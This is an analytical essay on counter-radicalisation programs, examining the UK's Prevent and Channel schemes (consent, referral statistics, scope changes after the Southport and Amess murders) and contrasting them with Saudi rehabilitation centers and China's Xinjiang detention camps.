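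The 949 cases that closed without further concerns make up 85 percent of closed cases, but this can't be the success rate of the mentoring, because the 949 include people who didn't consent. Given the three-month limit, nearly all of the 616 people who didn't consent should have left Channel by the time the Home Office counted, yet only 174 people appear as withdrawals. If all 616 refusals had closed, at least 442 of them would be among the 949, making up nearly half of those cases. Even if every open case were a refusal, at least 93 of the 949 would be refusals.

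This could have happened without anyone falsifying the figures. The Home Office's figures include people whom a panel adopted only to find out whether there was a risk, and people who already had support elsewhere. The recording system was also new. But the case of someone who refused a mentor and turned out to be harmless isn't evidence that mentors work.

### What the consent covers

Before support starts, someone has to explain to the person why he is being offered it, what the program aims to do, and how officials will use his data. He then normally signs an agreement. The Home Office requires the consent to be informed and free from coercion or duress. These are good rules. Of the people whose answer was recorded, 45 percent did not consent, which suggests that many feel able to say no.

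But the person consents only to the support. Officials rely on their legal powers to share information, so they don't need his permission to collect and discuss his school and health records. If a panel decides not to take on his case, he may never learn that the police screened him and the panel discussed him, because a general privacy notice on the Home Office website may count as sufficient notice.

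Officials can also stay involved after someone refuses. The police consider whether they are still concerned enough to manage the case themselves, in what they call a police-led partnership. The panel can reassess the person without his consent. The 6-month and 12-month reviews apply to every adopted case, so they seem to apply to people who refused.

Whether this makes the offer a threat depends on what the police would have done otherwise. If they would have watched him anyway because of what he had said or done, refusing a mentor leaves him no worse off. If they treat the refusal as a sign of danger, refusing makes him worse off. The Home Office presents police involvement as a response to any remaining risk rather than a penalty. But a 17-year-old may not see the difference when a professional offers him help and the police will hear his answer.

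The Home Office does not list the consequences of refusing among the things that staff must explain. Leaving them out avoids a warning that sounds like a threat ("you can refuse, but the police may then take over"), but someone who doesn't know this hasn't given fully informed consent. It would be better to tell him, and to promise that refusing won't count against him when the police assess the risk.

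A parent or guardian consents for a child. Of the cases Channel adopts, 39 percent involve children aged 11 to 15. Social workers can consent for a child in care, as they did for a 12-year-old in another of the Home Office's examples. Channel has to ask for consent again when the child turns 18.

A parent's refusal isn't always final. If officials think the child is at risk of significant harm, social services must be involved in the decision. Otherwise, if the child is willing, the police can consider supporting him without the parent's consent. Child protection often overrides parents, and Mill's harm principle doesn't apply to children. But under the guidance, harm includes "intellectual" and "social" harm as well as physical harm. It is easy to defend overriding a father who is helping his son join a terrorist group, but words this broad might also allow officials to override one who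 merely teaches his son political views they find intolerant, which is much harder to defend.

Trust is a bigger problem for Channel than for EXIT-Deutschland, which promises not to give the police information without the client's permission. Channel treats its cases as confidential, but the police sit on the panel and must investigate any possible crime they learn of. Courts and prosecutors can sometimes obtain a mentor's reports. Since January 2025, Channel has also been open to some people already under police investigation for terrorism. For them, talking honestly with a mentor could be risky, and accepting help might look like an attempt to impress investigators.

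Officials also keep records after the support ends. Councils keep panel minutes for as long as their own retention rules require, and assessments and minutes stay on a Home Office system "for future reference". In Prevent Watch's *Referred for No Ideology?*, a father says that his 10-year-old son's school essay on Palestine led to a referral, which officials later judged unnecessary. It took more than a year to confirm that they had removed the boy's data. Prevent Watch campaigns against the program and this is one family's account, but it shows how a referral can worry a family long after officials have stopped pursuing it.

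### The critics and the Home Office

Critics object partly to who gets referred. The Children's Commissioner for England found that officials closed 79 percent of the 4,715 referrals involving children in 2024–25 without taking them further through the program. Officers may have passed some of these cases to a more suitable service, so they can't all be counted as false positives, meaning people wrongly flagged as extremist risks. The Home Office acknowledged in an internal document, reported by the Financial Times and quoted by Open Rights Group, that practitioners sometimes used Prevent to try to speed up mental health or neurodiversity support. About a third of referrals in the year to March 2025 recorded at least one such condition.

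Amnesty International UK calls Prevent discriminatory and incompatible with human rights law. The Home Office's ethnicity figures don't show whether it discriminates, because 52 percent of referrals had no ethnicity recorded. Rights & Security International's *New Prevent data is clearer* objects that the government is "monitoring and changing what children and teenagers think", which would still be true if the program treated every group alike. That seems acceptable for a pupil planning to join a violent group but is harder to justify for one who has only picked up an ugly opinion, and officials can't always tell the two apart at the beginning.

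The Bingham Centre's Independent Commission on UK Counter-Terrorism went further and challenged the theory behind the program. It saw no evidence that radicalization predicts who will become a terrorist, according to GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says*. If that is right, officials can't justify monitoring people against their will just by calling them radicalized. It would still be reasonable to offer a mentor to a troubled adult who knows what he is accepting, just as a person can see a therapist without being at risk of committing a crime.

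Some professionals inside the system have doubts too. The Home Office describes an area where no cases had been open for ten months because panel members worried about stigmatizing people and sent them to other services instead. It treated this as a failure to follow the rules, suggested training and monitored later referrals. The Home Office may have been right that people were missing out on specialist help. But a local panel is supposed to check the police and the Home Office, and it becomes a weaker check if the Home Office corrects it for being too cautious.

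The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) replies that Prevent works outside the criminal system, that a referral creates no criminal record, and that Channel is voluntary. It also argues that officials need to intervene before an ideology takes hold. This reply addresses the charge that Channel punishes people for their opinions better than the charge of surveillance, since the checks happen before anyone asks for consent. And the earlier officials intervene, the less evidence they have, so they will probably flag more people who were never going to hurt anybody.

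### Whether the mentoring works

In November 2026, the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, examined Prevent's early intervention work in *Reducing Radicalisation*. It found evidence that the program benefits the people it supports and praised the way panels work together. But it reached no conventional conclusion on value for money because, it said, a reduction in terrorism is inherently difficult to prove.

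The National Audit Office also criticized the Home Office for doing too little to evaluate Channel's interventions. Its *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high* reported that 58 percent of people left Channel in 2024–25 with no further counter-terrorism concerns, far below the Home Office's figure of 85 percent, presumably because the two bodies counted different things. Repeat referrals fell from 34 to 21 percent over a decade, which is encouraging, but referrers and the kinds of cases they report changed a lot in that time, so mentoring might have had little to do with the fall.

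The auditors found evidence of benefits to individuals but no proof of fewer attacks. Prevent Watch (2026) therefore overstated the result when it announced that they had found "no evidence that Prevent is effective".

*Safeguarding arrangements for people at risk of radicalisation have not kept pace*, published by the police inspectorate HMICFRS in October 2026, called for enough qualified intervention providers to meet demand. If there are too few providers, a disappointing result could mean either that mentoring doesn't work or that people didn't get enough of it.

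The meta-analysis that Muibu and colleagues cite has encouraging results for psychosocial programs in general, but it can't show whether Channel's mentors add anything to ordinary help with school, work or mental health. Comparing people who accepted a mentor with people who refused one can't show this either, because those who refused may be less willing to change.

A study that used terrorist offenses to measure whether mentoring works would have to be even larger for Channel than for released prisoners, because most people in Channel have never committed one. If mentoring halved an offense rate of 0.4 percent, a researcher would need about 11,700 people with mentors and as many without to detect the difference, but Prevent has supported just over 6,000 people since 2015.

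A smaller study could look at more common outcomes, such as contact with extremist groups, violent behavior or return to school. In lower-risk cases, panels could offer everyone ordinary services and draw lots for who also gets an ideological mentor, so no one would go without help. If a lottery is unacceptable, researchers could use regional differences. In the year to March 2025, panels in the North West adopted 23 percent of referrals, compared with 14 percent in the South East. Some of that gap reflects differences in the cases, but the auditors also warned that the growing number of borderline cases could lead to inconsistent decisions. If similar teenagers got different decisions because of where they lived, following them up would test the mentoring more fairly than measuring the share of cases that close without concerns.

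## The UK Prevent strategy: from preventing violence to opposing ideas

Under the UK's Prevent strategy, a Channel panel can offer a mentor to someone who has never hurt or threatened anyone, partly because of what he believes. Prevent had a narrower purpose when the British government started it in 2003. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) traces how it grew. David Anderson, a senior barrister, wrote the review as interim Prevent commissioner after a teenager murdered three girls in Southport. Prevent officers had closed the teenager's case three times before the murders.

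### From terrorism to ideology

At first Prevent dealt only with Islamist terrorism. It aimed to stop young British Muslims from becoming radicalized and to help resolve international causes of tension. In 2007 the Home Office set up a unit to develop counter-narratives. The government was therefore already contesting ideas, but mainly those of al-Qaeda and similar groups, which openly called for killing.

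In 2011 the coalition government concluded that Prevent had "failed to confront the extremist ideology at the heart of the threat we face". It extended Prevent to every form of terrorism, including extreme right-wing terrorism. The strategy now also covered non-violent extremism, meaning views that a government classes as extremist even though the people who hold them neither use nor support violence.

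Extending Prevent to the far right meant treating dangerous people more equally, but including non-violent extremism changed what officials were looking for. A man might want a caliphate, hope to bring it about by preaching, and condemn every bombing. Under Prevent's original aim, he would have concerned officials only if he seemed likely to start supporting bombings. From 2011, his support for a caliphate could itself be part of the problem Prevent was supposed to solve.

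### A legal duty for teachers and doctors

In 2015, as hundreds of British people were traveling to Syria and Iraq, Parliament gave Prevent a legal basis. Schools, universities, health authorities, councils, police forces and prisons must now have "due regard to the need to prevent people from being drawn into terrorism".

The law mentions only terrorism, but the official guidance also tells education and health staff to watch for non-violent extremism, including "certain divisive or intolerant narratives which can reasonably be linked to terrorism". Anderson considers this sensible.

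A link between a narrative and terrorism could mean that hearing the narrative makes people more likely to become terrorists, or only that terrorists repeat it. Terrorists also repeat many things that law-abiding religious conservatives and nationalists say. A teacher worried about a pupil has to choose between these readings with little evidence about either.

The system gives her reasons to report him. Under police guidance, officers should gather more information if they reasonably suspect a Prevent issue, "however minor", so she can leave the hard judgment to them. If she says nothing and he later attacks someone, people will ask why she didn't report him. The education sector made 40 percent of Prevent referrals in the year to March 2024.

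Critics say the duty discourages free speech in classrooms and damages trust in teachers and medical staff. A pupil who thinks Islamic State has a point is probably better off saying so in class, where somebody can answer him, than in a private chat group. If he expects his teacher to tell the police, he may well choose the chat group.

### How much ideology a case needs

Prevent's staff were also seeing more people who were interested in violence but had no settled ideology. In the year to March 2018, officials classed almost 2,000 referrals as "mixed, unstable or unclear", and Channel adopted very few of them. In June 2019, senior Home Office and police officials wrote to Channel panels and local Prevent boards asking them to consider such people, including anyone with an "obsessive interest in public massacres of any kind". By 2020–21, the "mixed, unstable or unclear" category made up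 30 percent of the cases Channel adopted.

William Shawcross, whom the government had appointed to review Prevent, wanted it to focus more on ideology again. In the foreword to his report (UK government, 2023), he defended diverting people early as "far more humane" than waiting to punish them. But he thought Prevent was spending too much effort on people unlikely to become terrorists. He knew of no terrorist attack in the UK by someone with a mixed or unclear ideology, and he recommended that referrals should have "an identifiable ideological element". The government accepted his recommendations, and its paper *The response to the Independent Review of Prevent* repeated his call for more emphasis on ideology and less on broader problems such as mental health.

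Anderson found that the guidance never included this requirement and that practice hardly changed. He also pointed out that, by Shawcross's reasoning, if terrorist ideology is the only concern and a fixation on massacres doesn't count as such an ideology, Prevent should take on the Islamist who murdered a member of Parliament in 2021 but not the Southport killer.

In March 2024 the government adopted a new definition of extremism for England. It covers "the promotion or advancement of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance". The ideology must aim to "negate or destroy the fundamental rights and freedoms of others", to "undermine, overturn or replace" liberal parliamentary democracy, or to "intentionally create a permissive environment" for others to do either.

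Hatred or intolerance is enough to meet the definition, even without violence. It seems to cover someone who campaigns peacefully to replace Parliament with a religious government that would deny rights to unbelievers. It leaves out someone who holds the same beliefs but doesn't promote them, and a boy who is obsessed with school shootings but has no ideology.

Government departments use the definition to avoid giving extremist groups funding, a platform or legitimacy. It doesn't create a crime, and the word "extremism" appears nowhere in British statutes. So a group can lose a grant or a meeting with a minister because of the label, even if everything it says is legal. The definition also doesn't determine who enters Prevent. Since April 2024, Prevent has sorted cases into 16 categories of its own, which range from Islamist and extreme right-wing to environmental extremism and "no ideology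 identified". Anderson says the instructions for staff often, but not always, limit a category to the violent form of an ideology.

### Whether extremist opinions lead to violence

The government's argument for dealing with lawful opinions is roughly that terrorists need a story about who the enemy is and why killing him is justified. It argues that people who spread most of this story without calling for violence make their listeners more likely to accept the rest. A separate counter-extremism strategy in 2015 treated extremist ideologies as the root cause of terrorism and other social harms, and the 2024 definition includes a similar idea in the phrase "permissive environment".

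Terrorists nearly always have an ideology, but this can't show how much ideology contributed to their attacks, because British law counts violence as terrorism only if its purpose is to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. According to Anderson, 67 percent of terrorist attacks between 2018 and 2023 were Islamist, and most if not all of the others were extreme right-wing. These figures exclude murders like those committed by the Southport killer, whom the judge did not sentence as a terrorist because there was no evidence of such a cause.

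Life stories are somewhat better evidence. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the Conservative MP David Amess in 2021, told the police that his radicalization began in 2014. He first admired the Syrian rebels who were fighting President Assad, and later the "theological and state-building aspects" of Islamic State. Eventually he planned to kill an MP who had voted to bomb Islamic State. His opinions do seem to have led him to violence. But many people sympathized with the Syrian rebels in 2014, and one murderer's biography can't show how many of them went beyond sympathy.

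Anderson thinks most people with extremist beliefs don't turn to violence. Someone may want a caliphate, or believe the Great Replacement theory (that elites are deliberately replacing white populations through immigration), and still refuse to hurt anyone. He adds that even inside terrorist cells, people who joined through friends, family, criminal contacts or personal resentment may outnumber ideologues. According to GB News, the independent commission that doubted whether radicalization predicts terrorism went further and called Prevent's model of radicalization "flawed".

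The government and the commission could both be partly right, because an opinion can raise the risk of violence and still be nearly useless for predicting it. Suppose 2 in 100,000 people become terrorists, and holding some extremist opinion makes this 50 times more likely. Even with an effect this strong, if a program intervened with everyone who held the opinion, 999 of every 1,000 people it targeted would never have become terrorists anyway.

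Non-violent extremism may also sometimes prevent violence. A lawful radical group might give angry young men something to do besides violence, and members who reject terrorism may be more convincing to them than a government mentor. If so, driving such groups underground would make violence more likely. To find out, researchers would have to follow people with non-violent extremist views for years and compare them with similar people who don't hold those views.

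The government can argue publicly against views it dislikes without settling this, but it needs much better evidence before it asks a nurse to report a patient's opinions to the police. Anderson accepts that staff should notice non-violent extremism, but he doesn't think Prevent should lead efforts to counter it. He is persuaded by the view that offensive speech and belief fit better under education and community policy, partly because treating whole communities as a security problem may backfire.

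### Two attackers whose schools had raised the alarm

Harbi Ali's school in Croydon reported him to Prevent in 2014. Channel adopted his case, and the police commissioned seven mentoring sessions, three reports and two meetings between professionals. He attended only one session, where he hid his beliefs. Nobody carried out the six-month review. In 2016 he bought the knife he used to kill the MP David Amess in 2021.

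The mentor seems to have thought the job was to address religious views that, according to Anderson, had little to do with the concerns about terrorism. Prevent therefore addressed this man's ideas, but apparently the wrong ones. Anderson doubts that even a faultless program would necessarily have stopped him, since it would have had to detect beliefs he was hiding and then prevent a crime several years later.

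In the Southport case, a teacher reported Axel Rudakubana in December 2019, when he was 13. He had admitted taking a knife to his previous school ten times to stab someone, and he had searched for American school shootings during a lesson. The form listed his ideology as "School Massacre Ideology". Six days later he returned to his old school with a knife in his rucksack and attacked a pupil with a hockey stick.

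An assessor on a joint assessment team recommended sending the case to Channel, but the police case officer and the officer's supervisor closed it. The letter about people obsessed with massacres was only six months old, but the case never reached a panel that could apply it. The school made two more referrals, and the last one closed in May 2021. In July 2024 Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance workshop and seriously injured ten other people.

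According to The Political Quarterly, officials had also decided earlier that Jake Davison, who murdered five people in Plymouth in 2021, was not a terrorism risk.

### Anderson's answer and the changes of 2026

Anderson recommended that Prevent stay open to people who are fascinated by extreme violence but have no clear ideology. Their attacks look much like those of terrorists who act alone, and can cause as much fear. He also argued that officials often can't tell a fascination with violence from an ideology when a case first comes in, and sometimes still can't at trial. Sending the two groups to different services would require officials to make that distinction when they know least about the case.

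The counter-terrorism police feared that too many cases without an ideology would use up resources and make it harder to find "genuine terrorist threats". One suggestion was a separate system for these people. Anderson replied that someone has to deal with them either way, probably with much the same staff.

The 2015 duty also raises a legal problem because it concerns terrorism, which by definition requires a cause. A boy who wants to kill a lot of people but has no cause may not be at risk of terrorism in the legal sense. Anderson thought many such cases would qualify anyway, for instance because the boy might later adopt an ideology, but he suggested changing the law to remove the doubt.

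The Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026) accepted all ten of his recommendations. In February 2026 the department had already published principles stating that "a clear identifiable ideology is not mandatory to make or adopt a Prevent referral", which is nearly the opposite of what Shawcross had recommended three years earlier. A senior police officer must now approve the closure of any case involving a person who has been referred more than once. This rule would have applied to Rudakubana's second and third referrals.

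The change isn't complete. The National Audit Office says the Home Office and counter-terrorism police still don't agree on when someone who is fascinated by violence should qualify for Channel. A government taskforce is working on a new approach to such people. In a trial in nine local authorities, officials followed about 50 people who worried them but raised no terrorism concerns, to check that the right service took over after Prevent closed their cases.

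Since 2011, Prevent has covered non-violent extremist opinion, and it now also covers people who are interested in violence but hold no extremist views. The second extension is easier to defend, because a teenager who says he took a knife to school to stab someone gives people reason to worry whatever they think of his politics.

The Home Office also wants to find people online before a teacher or parent notices anything. It is testing ways to detect signs of risk on social media, and working with technology companies to identify people who may be about to engage with illegal terrorist content and refer them for voluntary help. Software flags an account based only on what the user has posted or viewed, without the personal knowledge a teacher usually has of a pupil. It can also check millions of accounts, so even a small error rate could produce many mistaken referrals.

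### The referral figures

News outlets have reported that 36 percent of referrals in the year to September 2025 concerned children aged 11 to 15. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* gives the count as 3,655 out of 10,293. The Home Office factsheet has no breakdown by age, so this figure comes from press reports of the official release. It counts referrals rather than children, and some people were referred more than once, so the 10,293 referrals concerned 9,957 people.

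The table compares that year with earlier ones. The figures for the year to March 2024 come from Anderson. Most figures for the year to March 2025 come from The Independent's *Record number of referrals to counter-terror programme Prevent, figures show* (2025), but the shares for each ideology come from The Straits Times' *UK reports record numbers referred to anti-radicalisation scheme*, and the last two rows come from Bro Radio's *Record number of referrals to counter terror programme as cases surge*.

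| | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 6,922 | 8,778 | 10,293 |
| Aged 11 to 15 | 40% | 36% | 36% |
| Extreme right-wing concern | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Islamist concern | 13% | 10% | 8% |
| No ideology identified | 44% | 56% | 56% |
| Adopted by Channel | 7% | 17% | 18% |

The share of young teenagers has fallen slightly since 2024, although their number has grown. The last two columns both show record years, but they overlap by six months and so count some of the same referrals. The overlap includes January to March 2025, the busiest quarter until then, with 3,287 referrals after the Southport case had been in the news.

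Referrals to Prevent rose by 39 percent in the year to September 2025. Extreme right-wing referrals rose by 42 percent, so their share of the total hardly changed. The Straits Times mentioned the electoral success of the anti-immigration party Reform UK alongside the 42 percent figure. The National's *Record rise in people referred to UK's Prevent deradicalisation programme* (2026) puts the right-wing rise at 20 percent, perhaps by confusing it with the share. Islamist referrals fell by 9 percent, to 860, though Channel adopted more Islamist cases than before.

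Ideology still matters a great deal to what happens after a referral. According to ASIS International's figures, Channel adopted only 7 percent of cases with no identified ideology. Right-wing cases made up 42 percent of the 1,810 adoptions, or about 760 people, which means that Channel adopted roughly 36 percent of right-wing referrals, about five times the rate for cases with no identified ideology. The right-wing cases may have been more dangerous, or panels may still find it easier to recognize a risk when it comes with a familiar ideology.

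Comparisons with earlier years need some care because staff began using new categories of concern in April 2024. The Home Office also described its figures for the year to March 2025 as "official statistics in development", saying it aimed to improve how it records the data.

### Overreach and missed threats

The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism* describes a program criticized from both sides. Its example of overreach is a 10-year-old Muslim boy whose case went to Prevent in 2015 because he wrote at school that he lived in a "terrorist house" when he meant a terraced house.

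Anderson says that some of the absurd referrals reported in the press did happen, but that one of the best-known stories "turned out to be highly misleading" after news outlets around the world had repeated it. Complaints about overreach also extend beyond referrals of Muslims. In The Muslim News, Prevent Watch reports hearing from more people after right-wing referrals in which "unpalatable views" became a counter-terrorism matter when they could have been "teachable moments".

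Many referrals appear to be unnecessary. The independent commission found that more than 90 percent of the 58,000 people reported since 2015 raised no counter-terrorism concerns. In 2024–25, according to the Children's Commissioner, schools and colleges got back at least 65 percent of the children's cases they had reported once those cases were closed. Some of those children no doubt needed help, but it isn't obvious why the police had to review their cases first.

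A mistaken referral can do harm, but less than some critics suggest. It doesn't appear on the background checks that employers use, and Anderson says it should normally have no effect on anyone's education or career. But the police keep the record for six years after the case closes, or longer if they see a policing reason to. They can also share information with MI5, the domestic intelligence service, within legal limits.

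Several United Nations bodies have called Prevent discriminatory. In 2024 the UN's committee on racial discrimination asked Britain to withdraw the Prevent duty on schools and other bodies, and in August 2026 it regretted how little detail the government had given about its reforms (Prevent Watch, 2026). Anderson doesn't accept the claim that staff unfairly target Muslims, because he finds it hard to reconcile with the referral figures. He cites a 2020 survey in which 56 percent of British Muslims had never heard of Prevent. After hearing a neutral explanation, 47 percent of British Muslims supported it outright and another 33 percent supported it with reservations. This is good evidence against the claim that most Muslims reject the program, but it doesn't show how people feel after their own child is referred, and a neutral explanation may leave out what worries the critics.

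The opposite charge is that Prevent misses real threats. The Week lists several attackers whose cases Prevent had handled, including Ahmed Hassan, who set off a bomb on a London train in 2017. Prevent had been dealing with him for over a year, and officials nearly dropped his case shortly before the bombing. A suspect in the April 2026 Golders Green stabbings had also been referred to Prevent in 2020, and officials shelved the case that year.

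To some extent, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. If the police pass more doubtful cases to Channel, they will catch a few more dangerous people and many more harmless ones. Anderson makes this point and adds that heavier intervention causes resentment in the communities whose members have to report their worries.

But the trade-off doesn't explain the two cases he reviewed. Schools reported both Harbi Ali and Rudakubana, so Prevent didn't miss them out of respect for lawful opinions. The failures came later, when Ali's mentoring lapsed and officers closed Rudakubana's file, which described a boy with a knife. Prevent could follow up such cases more carefully without asking teachers to report a wider range of political or religious views. Other attackers never came to Prevent's attention, and more referrals might conceivably have helped with some of them. Even in those cases,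 a report about weapons or threats would have given the police more to act on than a report about an opinion.

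## Saudi rehabilitation centers and the Xinjiang camps: re-education in detention

A teenager whom a British teacher reports to Prevent can turn down a mentor and go home, but Saudi Arabia and China have run programs for people held in detention. Both governments describe these programs as treatment or education for extremists and claim great success. The Saudi center in Riyadh has a sauna and a swimming pool, while people who spent time in the camps of Xinjiang, a region in northwestern China, report hunger, beatings and worse. The cruelty in Xinjiang is so obviously wrong that it can distract from other objections to re-education in detention, which are easier to see in the more comfortable Saudi program.

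### The Saudi program

The Saudi government started its program after a series of deadly attacks inside the kingdom in 2003. Boucek (2008), in *Counter-Terrorism from Within*, describes its three parts: prevention, to keep people from getting involved; rehabilitation, to get supporters and sympathizers to renounce violence; and aftercare, to help them return to society and keep them from relapsing.

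The Interior Ministry calls the process "intellectual treatment", and its website lists three stages: "correction", apparently in prison, then rehabilitation at a residential center, then further care. The website also carries a visitor's account, *Five Hours in the Chalets of the Clinic* (Zare, 2017). The center is named after its founder, Prince Mohammed bin Nayef. According to International Business Times' *Saudi Arabia*, the Riyadh site is as big as ten football fields and has 12 buildings with room for 19 prisoners each, or 228 in all. Its director said the aim was to restore the prisoners' intellectual and psychological balance through "dialogue and persuasion".

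Much of the dialogue is about religion. The scholars argue that a prisoner has misunderstood Islam, for example by thinking that it obliges him to fight, but they don't ask him to give it up. MintPress News also mentions psychological counseling, which may help a prisoner talk about things he wouldn't tell a cleric.

The Saudi program seems designed to do more than end violence. Bouzayan (2017), in *Rehab program helps 3,300 in 12 years*, a report in the Saudi Gazette, credits it with helping people to shed "deviant beliefs" and "come to the straight path". A Saudi prisoner apparently has to adopt a reading of Islam that the state's scholars approve of, whereas EXIT-Deutschland's clients can end up with a range of political views, as long as these are compatible with democracy.

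Horgan and Braddock found that the inducements in programs of this kind include money for the prisoner's family. It is decent to support a family whose earner is in prison. But if the payments depend on his cooperation, his wife and children lose money when he refuses, so he is less free to refuse than a man without a family. Releasing him only after relatives had vouched for him would have a similar effect, because they would have a strong reason to press him to cooperate and to watch him afterwards.

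### What the Saudi success rates measure

In January 2009, Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing De-Radicalization in Arab World* reported that about 1,400 of 3,000 participants had graduated and that the authorities had re-arrested 45 of the graduates, or about 3 percent. By 2017, according to Bouzayan, the center said that it had helped 3,300 people, including 122 former Guantanamo Bay prisoners, and that about 80 percent of graduates were living as normal citizens. MintPress News reports a claimed success rate of 87 percent.

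The program's reported failure rate among graduates is 3, 13 or 20 percent, probably in part because the figures define failure differently. A graduate who is unemployed and bitter but hasn't gone back to prison counts as a success if the measure is reoffending, but not if it is settling into society. The totals are also hard to reconcile, since a program that had 3,000 participants by 2009, kept running and opened new centers should have reached far more than 3,300 by 2017. Perhaps the earlier figure includes everyone who had counseling in prison and the later one only people who stayed at a center.

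The re-arrest figure also depends on who graduates. Officials choose which prisoners to release, and presumably they keep the ones they consider dangerous. If they judge this well, few graduates will return to terrorism even if the lessons have no effect. Few terrorist prisoners reoffend even without a program, too.

Sources at the center told the Saudi Gazette that some participants refused to give up their views. This admission makes the other figures a little more believable, because a program that only wanted good publicity would probably have left it out. It also raises the question of what happens to a man who listens politely for months, isn't persuaded, and says so.

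### Prisoners who had hurt nobody

The center has also held people who had nothing to do with terrorism. ADHRB's *Saudi Arabia’s Counterterrorism Rehabilitation Centers Also Hold Human Rights Defenders* (2019) gives the example of Mohammed al-Bajadi, who co-founded the Saudi Civil and Political Rights Association. The authorities imprisoned him in 2011 on charges that included founding an unlicensed organization and defaming the kingdom's reputation. They let him out of prison in April 2015 and then sent him to the center for four months. His support for civil and political rights seems to be the only thing the counselors could have tried to change.

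A terrorism conviction in Saudi Arabia doesn't show that the prisoner was violent. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that the kingdom's terrorism court sentenced al-Ghamdi to 20 years in May 2024 for peaceful activity on social media. His relatives say he was released in February 2025. The authorities have not published a list of the prisoners they freed around then or explained the terms of release, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them had to accept counseling. Britain has also widened its definition of extremism, but nobody there goes to prison just for meeting it.

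How far a prisoner can consent to the Saudi program depends on why he is there. A bomber serving a fair sentence can turn down early release without losing anything he was owed. But MintPress News says the center concentrated on men who had already served their sentences. Such men were owed their release, so if one has to attend the center before he can go home, his agreement is almost no evidence of consent. ADHRB notes that a February 2014 law lets the Saudi authorities hold suspects for six months and possibly another six, so a suspect could also be pressured to cooperate before any court had found him guilty.

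A prisoner might still welcome the counseling, perhaps because he has had doubts for years and a scholar is finally taking them seriously. But the staff can't easily distinguish him from a prisoner who has learned to say what they want to hear.

### Beards, names and television

China's government faced real attacks in Xinjiang. Riots broke out in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2009, and attacks in other Chinese cities killed scores of people. Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, make up about 45 percent of the region's 25.85 million inhabitants, and some were fighting in armed groups in Afghanistan and Syria. In May 2014 the government launched its "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, which it linked to religious extremism and separatism.

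The fullest official investigation of what followed is the assessment by the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022). The office studied Chinese laws and government statements, satellite images, and leaked documents. It also interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in detention facilities.

In April 2017 a regulation on "de-extremification" came into force in Xinjiang. It defines extremism much as other governments do, as inciting hatred or discrimination and advocating violence by distorting religious teachings or by other means. But it also prohibits 15 "primary expressions" of extremification, including "irregular beards", refusing to watch state television, and deliberately undermining family planning policies. The German broadcaster DW reported that the regulation also covered names that "exaggerate religious fervor" and required workers in stations and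 airports to deal with women in veils.

Local officials had already been using longer lists. One from December 2014 contained 75 signs of religious extremism, including suddenly giving up alcohol and tobacco, and resisting "normal" activities such as football and singing competitions.

A Muslim who becomes more devout may well stop drinking, but OHCHR found no empirical basis for linking such signs to terrorism. Judging by the government's own figures, the signs must have been poor at identifying terrorists. It says it arrested 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019. Even if all of them were Uyghurs and really were terrorists, that is about one Uyghur in 900, while millions of Uyghurs must have had a beard, a religious name, or a relative who didn't drink.

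The regulation is meant to "make religion more Chinese" as well as to prevent violence. So the authorities wanted to change how Muslims practiced Islam even where nobody was dangerous.

The 2017 version of the regulation didn't mention camps. Officials began sending people to them on a large scale in April 2017. In October 2018, the region revised the regulation and its counter-terrorism rules to permit what the government calls "vocational education and training centers". Until then, officials had been holding people for about 18 months without any apparent legal basis. Some legal experts think the revision didn't fix this, because Chinese law lets only the national legislature authorize taking away a person's liberty.

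### How officials selected people

On paper, three kinds of people could be sent to a camp. A court could send convicted terrorists or extremists who had served their time but still seemed dangerous. The police could send people whose involvement was too minor to be a crime. Prosecutors could drop a case and send the offender to a camp if his "subjective malice" wasn't deep, he repented, and he agreed to be educated. His alternative was prison. Saudi prisoners hear about a very similar choice at their first meeting.

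In practice, officials detained people on much broader grounds. A leaked spreadsheet, which journalists call the Karakax List, gives the reasons for sending 311 people from one district to the camps. Some had too many children or were "unsafe". Others wore a veil, were born in certain years, or had applied for a passport and then not left the country. Former detainees gave OHCHR similar reasons, such as traveling or downloading WhatsApp. Officials told some of them only that they were on a list or that there was a quota to fill.

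Under a quota, police in a district have to send people to the camps even if they can't find anyone who worries them. If they have to send 50 people and know of 5 dangerous ones, they will send 45 others. A British panel, by contrast, can adopt no cases if none are suitable.

Nobody outside the government knows how many people the camps held. In 2018 a UN committee cited estimates from tens of thousands to over a million. Researchers have used leaked records from some counties and townships to estimate that the authorities detained 10 to 20 percent of ethnic minority adults there in 2017 and 2018. OHCHR couldn't confirm a total but concluded that the camps held a substantial proportion of the region's Muslim minorities.

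### Inside the camps

None of the former detainees OHCHR interviewed had seen a lawyer, and none could leave, even for a visit home. They generally stayed for 2 to 18 months. Officials hadn't told them how long they would be there, and the law didn't define what a person had to learn or believe to be released. Some had to "choose" their offenses from a list of 70-odd crimes, often after months in detention. One man recalled that officials asked him to confess, "but I did not know what I was supposed to confess to".

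Lessons included Mandarin, but former detainees remembered mostly political teaching. They memorized Communist Party material, criticized themselves, and sang patriotic songs every day until their faces turned red. Guards forbade some of them to speak their own language. At night the detainees took two-hour shifts to make sure nobody in the room was praying.

About two-thirds of the former detainees described treatment, in the camps or on the way there, that OHCHR considers torture or other ill-treatment. They described guards beating them with electric batons while they were strapped into a restraining chair, pouring water in their faces, or keeping them alone for long periods. Many complained of constant hunger. Almost all said staff regularly gave them injections or pills that made them drowsy, without properly explaining what the drugs were. Some women described rape and other sexual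 violence. OHCHR found these accounts credible but couldn't say how widespread such abuse was.

Twenty-odd people who managed to leave China are not a random sample, so their answers can't show that guards tortured two-thirds of all detainees. People who were treated less harshly may have had less reason to speak to the UN. But two-thirds of OHCHR's interviewees reported threats or reprisals, mostly after speaking out about Xinjiang, and such threats and reprisals would keep other people with bad experiences quiet.

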